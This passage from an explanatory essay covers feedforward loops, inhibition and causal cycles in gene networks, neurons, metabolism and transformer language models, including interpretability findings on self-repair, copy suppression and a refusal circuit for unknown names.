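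The broader phenomenon is clearly worth explaining in aircraft and animals, because engines fail and tissue gets injured, and a backup matters when they do. The heads of a trained network do not fail in normal use. Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation may put the network into a state that no input could produce, and its behaviour there may be poor evidence of how it normally works. The case for including a backup is therefore much stronger if it also does the job on some ordinary inputs.

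The backup name movers seem to pass this test. Rushing and Nanda saw them move names on ordinary text, even though they don't normally do so on the indirect-object sentences. They suggest that several heads can respond to a signal that a name still needs moving, and that the earliest one to act normally removes the need for the others, which philosophers call *preemption*. On this view, the backups are ordinary name-moving components that happen to be idle on one kind of sentence. The suggestion doesn't extend to everything in a transformer, since previous-token and induction heads did not appear to be self-repaired.

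A component that opposes the name movers in the normal run also belongs to the mechanism, but calling it a backup misdescribes its role. LayerNorm is part of every run, but the logits after it get larger only because the experimenter made the residual stream smaller, so that part of self-repair is an effect of the experiment.

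## Feedforward loops and inhibition

When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, its features for Dallas affect the answer by way of the features for Texas and also directly. Lindsey and colleagues classify this combination as a *feedforward loop*, a term from biology for a pattern of three arrows:

A → B → C

A → C

A firm has the same arrangement if head office emails a new price to the sales staff and to their manager, who then tells the staff. We can identify the pattern with three interventions. Changing A changes B, changing B changes C while we hold A fixed, and changing A changes C while we hold B fixed. If changing A had no effect on C while we held B fixed, the arrangement would be a series. If changing A did not change B, A and B would act on C in parallel.

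The word "loop" is misleading, because the arrows form a ring only if one ignores their directions, and following them from A, B or C never leads back to the start. Baez and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Motifs and Emergent Feedback in Labeled Graphs*, follow the usual rule of calling a path feedback only if it closes on itself. A feedforward loop has two open paths from A to C. The sign of each path is the product of the signs of its arrows, as in any series. The loop is *coherent* if the two paths have the same sign and *incoherent* if their signs differ.

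For small changes, the effects of the two routes add:

total effect of A on C = (A → C) + (A → B) × (B → C)

The earlier example of a partial series, with *B* = 3*A* and *C* = 2*B* + *A*, is a coherent loop. If *C* = 7*A* − 2*B*, the loop is incoherent and the total effect of *A* on *C* is 7 − 3 × 2 = 1. An experimenter who changed only *A* in the second case would think that *A* hardly affects *C*, although both routes are strong.

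### What makes a pattern a motif

Any large network contains some feedforward loops by accident, so finding a few means little. A *motif* is a pattern that occurs significantly more often than in comparable random networks. Milo and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, applied this definition to gene networks, nervous systems, food webs, electronic circuits and web pages. They counted how often each of the 13 possible ways of connecting three nodes occurred.

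The result depends on what "comparable" means. A gene that controls a hundred others will produce many patterns with one source and two targets, however the rest of the network is wired. The random networks should therefore have the same nodes, each with the same number of incoming and outgoing arrows as in the real one. The textbook chapter *Analysis of feedforward loops* describes a simple way to build them: cut every arrow in half and tie each head to a randomly chosen tail. One then counts the pattern in many such networks and calculates

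*z* = (real count − average random count) / standard deviation of the random counts

Milo and colleagues called a pattern a motif if fewer than 1% of the random networks contained it at least as often as the real one. It also had to occur at least four times with entirely different nodes. These are their counts for the feedforward loop:

| Network | Real count | Random count |
|---|---|---|
| Genes of the bacterium *E. coli* | 40 | 7 ± 3 |
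| Genes of yeast | 70 | 11 ± 4 |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 125 | 90 ± 10 |

In the gene networks, an arrow means that the protein made from one gene helps to switch another gene on or off. The feedforward loop was the only one of the 13 patterns to qualify in *E. coli*, where it was nearly six times as common as expected by chance. In the worm, it was only about 40% more common than expected. Food webs had fewer feedforward loops than expected by chance, so not all large networks have an excess of them.

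A motif need not be common. *Stochastic dynamics and synchronization in motif-based neuronal networks* (2026) notes that feedforward loops are less frequent in absolute terms than single neurons and connected pairs. It still assigns 15% of the neurons in its simulated networks to these loops because they occur more often than expected by chance, which it treats as a sign of importance.

The textbook chapter also reports that three patterns are rarer than chance in gene networks: one source with two targets, two sources with one target, and a plain chain. These patterns may be rare only because feedforward loops are common, so the chapter's question about what problems they might cause in a larger circuit may have no answer. Every feedforward loop contains one of each pattern, with an extra arrow that closes it. The random networks keep each node's number of arrows, which nearly fixes the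 total of open and closed cases. Every additional feedforward loop therefore removes one open case of each kind. The chapter's normalised scores fit this explanation, at +0.5 for the feedforward loop and −0.5 for each of the other three.

Being a motif is evidence that a pattern deserves study, but it doesn't show what the pattern does or that natural selection favoured it for that effect. Milo and colleagues also acknowledge that their method would miss an important pattern that occurs no more often than expected by chance.

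### How the two routes combine

A feedforward loop's behaviour depends on the signs of its arrows and on how C combines its inputs. Each of the three arrows can be positive or negative, so there are eight types. Two of them make up about 84% of the feedforward loops in *E. coli* and 66% of those in yeast, according to the figures in *Analysis of feedforward loops*. In both types, A activates B and C, but B activates C in one and suppresses it in the other.

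Suppose first that all the arrows activate and that C needs both A and B. When A switches on, the cell starts to make B's protein at a constant rate and loses it in proportion to the amount present. If *a* is the rate of loss and *Y* is the level at which production and loss balance, the amount after time *t* is

*y*(*t*) = *Y*(1 − e^(−*at*))

C switches on when this amount reaches a threshold *K*. Setting *y*(*T*) = *K* gives e^(−*aT*) = 1 − *K*/*Y*, and so the delay is

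*T* = (1/*a*) ln(1/(1 − *K*/*Y*))

If B's protein has a half-life of 30 minutes, then *a* = (ln 2)/30, or about 0.023 per minute. With a threshold at half the steady level (*K*/*Y* = 0.5), the delay is 30 minutes. It falls to about 12 minutes if *K*/*Y* is 0.25 and rises to about 100 minutes if *K*/*Y* is 0.9. If the threshold is above the steady level, C never switches on.

A signal shorter than the delay therefore has no effect on C. When A switches off, however, C stops at once because it needs both inputs.

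The filter can fail when brief signals come close together. For example, if *K*/*Y* = 0.5 and two 20-minute signals are separated by a 10-minute gap, B reaches 37% of its steady level during the first signal, which is too low to switch on C, and falls to 29% in the gap. B then reaches the threshold about 15 minutes into the second signal, and C switches on.

If either A or B is enough, the delay moves to the other end. C starts as soon as A does, but when A stops, the remaining B keeps C going until it has decayed to the threshold. This takes

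*T*′ = (1/*a*) ln(*Y*/*K*)

With *K*/*Y* = 0.5 this is again 30 minutes, so C continues through any shorter gap in the signal if B had fully built up beforehand. *E. coli* seems to use this version to build flagella, the whip-like filaments it swims with. The flagella genes stay active for about an hour after their main activator stops, roughly the time it takes to build a flagellum's motor. In bacteria that lack the intermediate gene, the flagella genes switch off immediately.

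In the third variant, A activates C while B suppresses it. C starts at once but stops when B reaches its threshold, even though A is still on, which produces a pulse of length *T*. If C's protein decays at the same rate as B's, the protein climbs to a fraction *K*/*Y* of the level it would have reached without B, and then declines.

| Rule at C | When A switches on | When A switches off |
|---|---|---|
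| A and B both needed | C starts after a delay | C stops at once |
| Either is enough | C starts at once | C stops after a delay |
| A activates, B suppresses | C starts at once, then stops | C stays off |

If B suppresses C only partly, C settles at a lower level but gets there sooner. Suppose that B cuts C's production to 20% of the original rate. C's final level is then 20% of the unsuppressed level, so C is halfway there at 10%. At the original rate of production this takes less than 5 minutes, compared with 30 minutes for a gene that produces at the lower rate from the start. C then overshoots and falls back. In *E. coli*'s genes for using the sugar galactose, such a loop makes the response about three times as fast as in a similar system without one. The speed-up disappears when experimenters mutate the site where the suppressing protein binds. This is good evidence that the suppression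 causes the speed-up, because the mutation removes only the arrow from B to C and leaves both A and B in place.

### The arabinose experiment

Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003), in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, tested the first variant in living cells. *E. coli* can feed on the sugar arabinose, but it uses glucose first when available. When glucose runs short, a small molecule called cAMP builds up and activates the protein CRP. CRP switches on the gene for a second protein, AraC, and the two together switch on the genes for digesting arabinose. In the diagram, CRP is A, AraC is B, and the genes for digesting arabinose are C.

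The experimenters suddenly added or removed cAMP and tracked the response with a fluorescent protein that the cells made when the arabinose genes were active. For comparison, they used the genes for digesting lactose, which CRP also activates but without a feedforward loop. When cAMP was added, the arabinose genes started about 20 minutes later than the lactose genes. When cAMP was removed, they stopped without any extra delay. Stray cAMP pulses of about this length occur naturally when the bacteria switch food sources, so the delay would keep the cells from making enzymes they don't need.

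The experiment clearly shows the predicted asymmetry, but it is weaker evidence that the wiring causes it, because the arabinose and lactose systems differ in more than one regulatory connection. The flagella and galactose experiments are stronger evidence that wiring is the cause because each compares a system with an altered version of itself.

### Feedforward and lateral inhibition

Neurons use the opposed version of the loop on a much shorter timescale. In *feedforward inhibition*, a signal excites a target neuron directly and also excites an inhibitory neuron, which suppresses the target. The inhibition arrives slightly later because it crosses an extra synapse, so the target has only a short time to fire.

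In 2001 Frédéric Pouille and Massimo Scanziani measured this time in slices of rat hippocampus. They stimulated two sets of nerve fibres leading to the same neuron and varied the interval between them. Two inputs that were each too weak to make the neuron fire alone could do so together only if they arrived within about two milliseconds of each other. When they blocked inhibition with a drug, the neuron could combine inputs that were much further apart. Feedforward inhibition therefore makes the neuron a coincidence detector. The inhibition was much stronger at the cell body than on the dendrites, the branches where most excitatory signals arrive, so the dendrites could still add up signals over a longer period.

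The pulse in the gene circuit lasted half an hour, nearly a million times as long. In both cases, the indirect route is slower than the direct one and has the opposite sign. Milo and colleagues' count can't show how many of the worm's 125 feedforward loops work this way, because their graph does not record whether each synapse excites or inhibits.

*Lateral inhibition* has a similar name but a different graph. Each input excites its own target and inhibits the neighbouring targets, so its positive and negative effects fall on different neurons. Suppose that six cells in a row receive light of strength 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 20, and that each cell's output is its own input minus 0.2 times the input of each neighbour. If the light continues unchanged beyond both ends of the row, the outputs are 6, 6, 4, 14, 12 and 12. The cell on the dark side of the edge responds less than the other dark cells,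 and the one on the bright side responds more than the other bright cells. The edge therefore stands out, while the evenly lit areas on either side produce a weaker response than they would without inhibition.

In this example the inhibition depends on the neighbours' *inputs*, so influence never returns to where it started. If it depends on their *outputs*, each cell suppresses its neighbours and they suppress it in return, which creates closed paths. Both arrangements sharpen edges. Keffer Hartline and Floyd Ratliff found the second in the eye of the horseshoe crab in the 1950s.

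### Which functions need a delay

Ignoring brief signals, outlasting brief gaps, producing a pulse, speeding up a response and narrowing the time for firing all depend on the indirect route through B being slower. C responds to the difference between A's activity now and its activity a moment earlier. None of these functions can occur in a single forward pass of a trained network, even if the graph is identical, because the input is fixed and each component calculates its output once. The layers run in order, but C does not start until the outputs of both A and B are ready, so it never receives A's signal without B's.

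Text has an order, and an attention head could respond only to something that persists over several words. It would do this by comparing positions in the text, which are all available to it at once, without waiting for a signal from a slower route.

Some uses of the pattern need no delay. Lateral inhibition works on a still image, as the row of six numbers shows. An opposed feedforward loop can also pick out a middle range of values. Let A have the value *x*, and let B and C be neurons that replace negative sums with zero:

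*B* = max(0, *x* − 1)  and  *C* = max(0, *x* − 2*B*)

As *x* rises from 0 to 1, C rises with it. Above *x* = 1, B becomes active and C falls, reaching zero at *x* = 2 and staying there. C is therefore active for moderate values of A but not for high ones, which a neuron of this kind can't achieve with a single input.

The coherent version is less useful when the input is fixed. If B depends only on A, and C needs both, then C switches on whenever A is above the higher of two thresholds, so a single arrow from A to C with that threshold would have the same effect. B makes a difference when it also has other inputs, or when it responds to only some of the things that activate A. In the second case, a network can have a default and exceptions to it.

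### Known and unknown names

Lindsey and colleagues found such a default in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. No well-known athlete has that name, and the model apologised and said it could not find a record of him. When they gave it the name in a plain sentence to complete, outside the assistant chat format, it guessed pickleball.

In the conversation, a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology. Features that respond to any conversation with an assistant activated this group directly, so the model refuses by default, not only after it has looked for an answer and failed. A general feature for first names activated "unknown name" features, which added to the effect, so the model treats a name as unfamiliar unless something indicates otherwise.

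For Michael Jordan, something does. His name activates features about him, and these activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress both the "unknown name" and the "can't answer" features. The model answers "Basketball". If we group the features that recognise him into one node, the name has two opposed routes to the same target:

name → "unknown name"

name → recognition ⊣ "unknown name"

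The flat-ended arrow stands for suppression. This is an incoherent feedforward loop, but it produces no pulse. Both influences are already present when the target is calculated, so the model does not begin to refuse and then change course. The loop works more like the logical rule "a name, and not a recognised one". The rule is useful because only some names activate the recognition features. If every name did, the loop would only weaken the default.

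Interventions support this account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with a word like "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The team concludes that it has found only part of the mechanism.

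The circuit also explains one kind of false answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the recognition features were weakly active, presumably because his name was familiar, and they suppressed the refusal even though the model lacked the answer. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model refuse. Recognising a name is only a rough guide to knowing the fact in question, and this loop has no feedback through which a wrong answer could correct it.

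### Correction without feedback

A later component can correct an earlier one without affecting it. The best-studied example is historical by now, a single attention head in the eleventh of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. *Copy Suppression* explained in 2023 what this head does on ordinary text, using "All's fair in love and" as an example:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, in this case "love".
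2. The head detects this prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love" as the next word, which leaves more probability for "war".

The copying components raise the score directly and lower it indirectly through this head, so together with the head they form an incoherent feedforward loop. The head changes only the sum to which the copying components have contributed. It doesn't change their activity, because they have already finished their part of the forward pass, whereas a thermostat that switches off a heater changes what the heater does next.

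To test the account, the researchers examined the head's weights. For about 96% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, a prediction of the token matched that token better than any other. For about 85%, attending to the token put it among the ten tokens the head suppressed most. When the researchers removed everything from the head's output except these two operations, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. That is a high figure for a component studied on general text, although the account does not cover exactly when the suppression occurs or how strong it will be.

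The correction helps on average but can be wrong. In the indirect-object sentences, the head lowers the copied name's score even though that name is the right answer. The forward pass doesn't feed the error back to the head, so only a later component could compensate for it.

Newer models may contain something similar. Lindsey and colleagues often saw features in the late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku that become active just before a particular word and make that word less likely. One counteracts "Austin" in the question about Dallas. The researchers suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure what role the features play or why they appear only in late layers.

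### Counting motifs in trained networks

Individual feedforward loops are easy to find in language models, but the architecture makes it hard to interpret counts of them like those biologists make. In a plain layered network, connections run only from one layer to the next, so a three-neuron feedforward loop is impossible because the direct route would have to skip a layer. Matteo Zambra and colleagues therefore had to look for larger motifs when they studied networks of this kind in 2020. They found that training shaped these motifs but that the initial weights could strongly bias the result.

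In a transformer, the residual stream gives every early component a possible direct route to every later one. Lindsey and colleagues report that one feature often influences another by several paths of different lengths, as when the Texas features promote "Austin" both directly and through the features for saying "Austin". Of the 13 three-node patterns, a graph of a forward pass can contain only the four with no closed path: the feedforward loop, the chain, one source with two targets, and two sources with one target. If we compared the graph with random networks that allow closed paths, we would find an excess of these four, but only because a forward pass runs in one direction.

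The number of arrows matters too. Take three features in successive layers, and suppose that each of the three possible arrows is present with probability *p*, independently of the others. The share of feedforward loops among connected triples is then

*p*³ / (*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)) = *p* / (3 − 2*p*)

If three nodes have a fixed order and each possible forward arrow is present independently with probability *p*, the expected share of connected triples that are feedforward loops is about 4% when *p* is 0.1, 25% when *p* is 0.5 and 75% when *p* is 0.9. A researcher who lowers the cut-off for drawing arrows will therefore find that feedforward loops become the most common pattern, even in a graph wired at random. A fair comparison needs random graphs that keep the same order of layers and the same number of arrows into and out of each node.

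Even then, an excess would not show that the pattern helps the network to do anything. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) tests this more directly. It studies small networks whose connections can form closed paths, and counts all 16 three-node patterns in each, including the three in which at least one node is unconnected. It then trains a separate network to predict from structural features how well each small network computes, and checks the predictions on networks left out of the training. If motif counts improve these predictions, they carry information about what a network can do, whether or not the motifs are more common than expected by chance.

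## Cycles

In a feedforward loop, every path that starts at A ends at C. In a cycle, the path comes back. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, define a cycle as a path along the arrows from one node to another, plus an arrow from the last node to the first:

A → B → C → A

An arrow from a node to itself also counts.

To test for a cycle, we hold A at one value and then at another, and record the signal that returns from C each time. If the signal differs, A affects itself through the other nodes. Physiologists call this test *opening the loop*. Watching A for changes wouldn't work, because setting A suspends the rule through which the influence would return. The test rules out cycles that appear only because we have merged nodes, like the one between the editor and the writer.

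### Three meanings of "cycle"

People also use "cycle" for a process that repeats in time and for a material cycle, in which a substance is used up and regenerated. Each of the three kinds of cycle can occur without the others.

Two shops that match each other's prices form a closed path of influence, although the prices may stay the same for months. A stone wall warms every day and cools every night, but it has no effect on the sun. Water evaporates from the sea, falls as rain and runs back down a river. The sea is so large that damming one river makes no noticeable difference to how much water evaporates, so the river has hardly any influence back on the sea. If the flow is steady, the state of the whole system doesn't go through a repeating pattern either, even though each drop makes the same journey again and again.

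| Example | Closed path of influence | Repeats in time | Material regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two shops that match prices | Yes | No | No |
| A wall in the sun | No | Yes | No |
| A steady river returning water to the sea | Hardly | No | Yes |
| The circulation of the blood | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The circulation involves three kinds of cycle: the heart beats rhythmically, the blood loses oxygen and picks it up again, and the amount of blood that returns to the heart affects how strongly it contracts at the next beat. A rhythm is weak evidence of a closed causal path, though some closed paths produce rhythms, such as the one behind the body's daily clock.

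### The citric acid cycle

Biochemists arrived at cycles by first looking for chains of reactions. In Sweden, Torsten Thunberg studied how tissues remove hydrogen from small organic acids, and by 1920 he had worked out a chain that led from succinate through several other acids to acetate. He could not extend it in the same way, because removing two more hydrogen atoms from acetate would not give any known compound. He therefore proposed that two molecules of acetate each lose one hydrogen atom and join to form succinate, the first compound in the chain, which would make the chain a cycle. The proposal was chemically plausible, but it turned out that animal tissue does not carry out this step.

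Hans Krebs and William Johnson had better evidence for the cycle they proposed in 1937. Albert Szent-Györgyi had found that adding a little of certain acids to minced pigeon muscle made it use far more oxygen than it needed to burn the added acid. This suggested that the muscle was regenerating the acid and using it repeatedly. Krebs and Johnson found the same effect with citrate. Others had just worked out how citrate breaks down, and Krebs and Johnson showed that muscle makes citrate when given oxaloacetate, which closed the ring:

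oxaloacetate → citrate → α-ketoglutarate → succinate → fumarate → malate → oxaloacetate

On each turn of the cycle, a two-carbon fragment from food joins oxaloacetate, which has four carbons, to make citrate, which has six. Two carbons then leave as carbon dioxide, and the remaining four form oxaloacetate again, which can join another fragment. Krebs and Johnson did not know exactly what the fragment was. Biochemists identified it as acetyl coenzyme A in 1951.

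One of the strongest tests of the cycle used malonate, a poison that blocks one step by inhibiting the enzyme between succinate and fumarate. If this step were the only route between them, poisoned muscle could not turn fumarate into succinate. Krebs and colleagues found that it did when oxygen was available, which makes sense if the fumarate went through the other steps of the cycle.

Krebs thought that such cycles achieve something that reversible reactions cannot. A reversible reaction between two substances reaches a balance, where it runs equally fast both ways and produces no further net change. Running it backwards also undoes whatever the forward reaction achieved. A metabolic cycle returns to its starting substance by different reactions, at least one of which hardly runs backwards under the conditions in a cell. The cycle therefore keeps turning in one direction as long as fuel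 arrives, and each turn burns two more carbons.

### Do cycles need a different kind of explanation?

Bechtel (2011), in *Mechanism and Biological Explanation*, argues that the basic account of mechanisms is insufficient for organisms because of cycles. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An account of a mechanism that runs from start to finish assumes that its operations follow one another in a sequence.
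2. Living things have to maintain themselves as systems distinct from their surroundings, and this depends on cyclic organisation.
3. In a cycle, what each part does depends on parts downstream of it.
4. Someone who steps through the cycle in the mind therefore gets back to the first part and finds that its situation has changed. With several parts that interact in this way, it is hard to tell what the whole will do.
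5. Biologists therefore need computational models that put the parts back together and calculate their behaviour over time, as well as research on the parts themselves.

A small example supports the third premise. Suppose that 100 molecules of a carrier pass through three forms in a ring, and that a molecule spends an average of 10 minutes in the first form and 5 in each of the others. A full turn takes 20 minutes, so at a steady rate 5 molecules pass each point every minute, and the forms contain 50, 25 and 25 molecules. If the first reaction runs twice as fast, a molecule spends 5 minutes in the first form and a full turn takes 15 minutes. About 6.7 molecules then pass each point every minute, and each form contains about 33. Speeding up one step has changed the amount of every form, including the one just before it in the ring. The flow has risen by only a third, whereas doubling the speed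 of the slowest station on an assembly line can double the output.

But the same example weakens the fourth premise, since a line of arithmetic was enough to solve it. The difficulty is much greater when effects are not proportional to their causes. Take a population whose size next year depends on its size *x* this year, measured as a share of the largest possible population:

next *x* = *rx*(1 − *x*)

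The population settles at about 0.64 if *r* is 2.8, but if *r* is 3.9 it typically fluctuates without ever settling into a repeating pattern. A single step is easy to calculate, but it is very hard to predict the result of thousands of steps without carrying them out, even though this graph has only one node, with an arrow to itself.

Mechanisms without cycles can also require a computer to understand. A forward pass through a large transformer contains no cycle, yet nobody could follow it in their head. But a mechanism with cycles can require a computer even when it has only a few parts. Bechtel's argument is convincing about how we come to understand such systems, but it bears less on what a mechanism is. Bich and Bechtel (2022), in *Organization needs organization*, accept that cycles don't fundamentally change the idea of a mechanism. A cyclic mechanism still has distinguishable parts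 that do different things, each passing something on to others.

Other mechanists think the sequential reading was partly an accident of wording. Matthiessen, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Systems Biology*, suggests that the phrase about start and finish conditions made people think linear processes were the fundamental kind. Following Craver and Darden, Matthiessen distinguishes three ways a mechanism can be responsible for a phenomenon: it can *produce* a result at the end of a process, *underlie* the behaviour of a whole, or *maintain* a steady state against disturbances. The networks of genes and proteins that keep a cell stable are responsible in the second and third ways, neither of which requires a finish condition.

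### Self-repair

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen thought that one kind of cycle does separate organisms from machines. An organism's enzymes turn food into other substances, but enzymes wear out, so something has to make new ones. Whatever makes them wears out as well:

enzymes: food → products

repair system: products → new enzymes

replacement system: enzymes → new repair system

Adding another system to renew the last one doesn't solve the problem, because the new system must also be renewed. Rosen proposed that the organism's own products do the renewing instead, so the chain of repair forms a loop. The organism still takes in food from outside, but it makes all the components that carry out its production. Rosen concluded in *Life Itself* (1991) that an organism is not a mechanism.

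Bich and Bechtel reply that Rosen was attacking a notion of mechanism based on Newtonian mechanics, not the one mechanists now use. Machamer and colleagues also allowed for cycles from the start. Rosen's conclusion therefore doesn't follow for mechanisms in the current sense, but he did identify a kind of dependence that ordinary mechanistic explanations leave out.

Moreno, Mossio and Montévil describe this dependence as *closure of constraints*. A constraint steers a process, as an enzyme steers a reaction. Constraints are closed when each one depends on others in the same system for its existence and activity. Bich and Bechtel treat this closure as a second kind of organisation. They argue that combining mechanisms into ever larger ones explains phenomena such as how an organism gets energy, but never explains the organism as a system that maintains itself.

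It seems simpler to treat self-maintenance as one more phenomenon, as Matthiessen does. To explain a single turn of the citric acid cycle, we can take its enzymes as given, because they last far longer than one reaction. To explain why a cell is still working a month later, we have to include the processes that make new enzymes. These processes need energy from the citric acid cycle, so adding nodes for them to the graph creates a new closed path. Explaining the longer period takes more components, but they still make different contributions that depend on one another.

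### Causal graphs with cycles

The standard theory of causal graphs excludes cycles. Without them, we can calculate each node after the nodes that feed into it, and one pass gives exactly one answer. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, use two equations to show that a cycle may not have exactly one answer. We can apply their equations to our shops. If each shop charges what the other charges (*x* = *y* and *y* = *x*), they can share any price. If the first charges £1 more than the second while the second matches the first (*x* = *y* + 1 and *y* = *x*), no pair of prices satisfies both equations.

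Cycles also cause problems for calculating probabilities. A Bayesian network, an acyclic graph with probabilities attached, gives the probability of a whole state as a product, with one factor for each node given its direct causes. *Inferring cellular networks*, a review of methods for mapping gene regulation, points out that this calculation cannot be used when the graph has cycles. Suppose two coins always show the same face, and each is treated as the cause of the other. If one shows heads, the other does so with probability 1. The product for two heads is therefore 1 × 1 = 1, and so is the product for two tails. These add up to 2, but the probabilities of all possible states must add up to 1.

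Interventions make matters worse, because a cyclic model with one solution may lose it when we set a value by hand. Suppose that shop B copies shop C's price, while C charges B's price plus an adjustment A, which C's manager sets at £10 minus B's price:

*A* = 10 − *B*,  *B* = *C*,  *C* = *B* + *A*

The only solution is an adjustment of zero and a price of £10 in both shops. But if we fix the adjustment at zero, any shared price fits, and if we fix it at £1, none does.

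We also can't tell from the equations whether the shops ever reach £10. Suppose all three values change once a day, based on the previous day's values, and the adjustment starts at £1 instead of zero. After eight days B charges £12 and C charges £7, and the swings keep growing.

One solution is to *unroll* the cycle by drawing a separate copy of each component for each moment, as *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* explains:

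A₁ → B₂ → C₃ → A₄ → B₅ → …

All the arrows now point forward in time, so the graph has no cycle. *MR2G*, a genetic method from 2026, uses this approach for traits that may influence each other. In its model, each trait keeps its previous value and adds the effects of the latest changes in other traits. If one trait has just risen by 2 and its effect on another is 0.3, the other rises by 0.6 at the next step.

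The alternative is to keep the cycle and find conditions under which it causes no trouble. Bongers and colleagues define a class of *simple* models, in which every subset of the variables has exactly one solution once the others are fixed. Such models may contain cycles but keep most of the convenient properties of acyclic ones, and they still have a solution after any intervention. The model of the shops doesn't meet this condition because B and C have no unique solution when A is fixed. It would meet it if C charged *half* of B's price plus the adjustment.

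A cyclic model of this sort usually describes an equilibrium. It is compact but omits the path to the equilibrium, which matters a good deal for the shops. An unrolled model includes the path, but it needs a node for every component at every moment, and the modeller must decide how long a moment is. In *Modelling mechanisms with causal cycles*, Clarke, Leuridan and Williamson (2014) use networks whose nodes may contain further networks, which suits components that are themselves mechanisms. They regard cycles as a serious problem for such models because cycles are so common in mechanisms. To handle them, they combine two strategies, one for systems in equilibrium and one for change over time.

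### Is a cycle only a long series?

If we can unroll any cycle, then for events, cycles are just long series and the term is unnecessary. What A does now can affect what A does later, but not what it is doing now or did before. Bongers and colleagues likewise say that the processes behind cyclic models are acyclic over time. The unrolled graph isn't always strictly a series, though. If A keeps part of its earlier value, as the traits in MR2G do, A₁ affects A₄ through that retained value as well as through B and C.

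The objection fails for components. On an assembly line with nine stations, we can break the fifth and leave the second and eighth working. In nine steps of a cycle with three parts, A, B and C, B carries out the second, fifth and eighth steps, so breaking it stops all three. Someone who had only the unrolled graph, with no record of which nodes were copies of the same part, would get this wrong. Adding that record restores the information that the cycle contained. Similarly, engineers unroll recurrent neural networks for training but make all the copies share the same weights.

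A series also has only as many steps as it has parts. If each part passes on exactly what it receives, a signal leaves a three-part series after three steps but can go round a three-part cycle indefinitely. A few parts arranged in a cycle can therefore keep a signal for much longer than any of them could alone.

### Loops in a fly larva's brain

*Effective connectivity*, a review of how brain regions influence one another, describes the brain as a cyclic graph in which every region has connections to and from every other, at least through intermediate neurons. But grouping many neurons into one region can create cycles that no single neuron is part of. Identifying the neurons that are in cycles requires a map of the connections between individual neurons.

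Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023), in *The connectome of an insect brain*, produced such a map for a fruit-fly larva, with 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses. They simulated signals spreading from each neuron across up to five synapses. Signals passed more readily between neurons that shared many synapses. They then checked which of the neurons reached could complete a loop by sending a signal back within five synapses. They found at least one such loop for 41% of the brain's neurons. Many loops were nested, with return paths of different lengths between the same two neurons.

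The differences between types of neuron are more informative than the total, since a randomly wired network would also contain loops. For each type, the team calculated the average share of a neuron's downstream partners that send a signal back:

| Type of neuron | Partners that send a signal back |
|---|---|
| Dopamine neurons, which drive learning | 57% |
| Neurons that feed back onto these modulatory neurons | 51% |
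| Output neurons of the learning centre | 45% |
| Neurons that combine learned and innate values | 42% |
| Projection neurons, which carry sensory signals inward | 1.2% |
| Kenyon cells, which represent stimuli in the learning centre | 0.1% |

Loops are therefore concentrated in the circuits for learning, while the early sensory pathways run almost entirely one way. The figure for Kenyon cells is based only on synapses from one neuron's axon (its output branch) to another's dendrites (its input branches), which make up about two-thirds of all synapses. Winding and colleagues also describe synapses between axons, through which Kenyon cells and dopamine neurons affect each other in both directions. Counting these would put many more Kenyon cells in loops.

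The connections between the brain and the nerve cord show how a cycle can disappear at a finer scale. Some neurons carry signals down from the brain to the cord and others carry signals up, so a graph with one node for the brain and one for the cord has a cycle. Yet the team found no pair of descending and ascending neurons with direct connections in both directions. They found zigzags, in which a descending neuron connects to an ascending one, which connects to a different descending neuron. In one zigzag, the first descending neuron makes the larva stop and the second makes it back up. Larvae often stop and then back up, so the ascending neuron may help them move from one action to the next.

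These results are a map of roads, in Glennan's sense. The simulated signals show where influence could return but not how strongly it does, and the simulation treated excitatory and inhibitory synapses alike.

### A three-part cycle in the zebrafish

Vishwanathan, Sood and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting modular functions and neural coding of behavior from a synaptic wiring diagram*, came closer to linking a particular cycle to behaviour. They mapped 2,884 neurons in the brainstem of a larval zebrafish, including those that hold the eyes in position after a brief command moves them. To do this, these neurons have to stay active for seconds after the command.

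To look for structure among the eye-movement neurons, the team calculated the *eigenvalues* of their connections. An eigenvalue is the number by which one pass through the connections multiplies a certain pattern of activity. Suppose that three groups form a cycle and that each passes on *g* times the activity it receives. Three passes bring any pattern back to where it started, multiplied by *g*³, so each eigenvalue *λ* satisfies

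*λ*³ = *g*³

One solution is *g* itself. The other two are complex numbers at the same distance from zero, and plotting all three gives a triangle.

The real connections produced two such triangles, which were absent when the researchers shuffled the connections. Sorting the neurons into seven groups by their connections revealed two cycles of three groups each. One cycle connects mainly to neurons that move the eye on the same side of the body, and the other to neurons that move the opposite eye. The seventh group consists mostly of neurons involved in balance. When the researchers separated the two cycles and shuffled the connections within one, only that cycle's triangle disappeared.

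To test whether the cycles explain how the fish holds its gaze, Vishwanathan and colleagues built a simulated network from the map and compared it with recordings from other fish. The network predicted fairly well how strongly different types of neuron respond to eye position. But because they had scaled the connections to make activity persist, the model can't show that the wiring is strong enough to hold the eyes still.

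They also tested which features of the wiring mattered. The model no longer matched the recordings when they shuffled all the connections together, but when they shuffled them within and between just two groups, roughly one for each eye, it did about as well as with all seven groups. Two groups are too few for a three-part cycle, though neurons within each group can still excite one another. The evidence therefore supports including recurrent connections in general, but not the three-part order, in the explanation of how the fish holds its gaze. The recordings covered only the slowest changes in activity, which were nearly the same in both models, so faster recordings might still show what the three-part order does.

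## Negative and positive feedback

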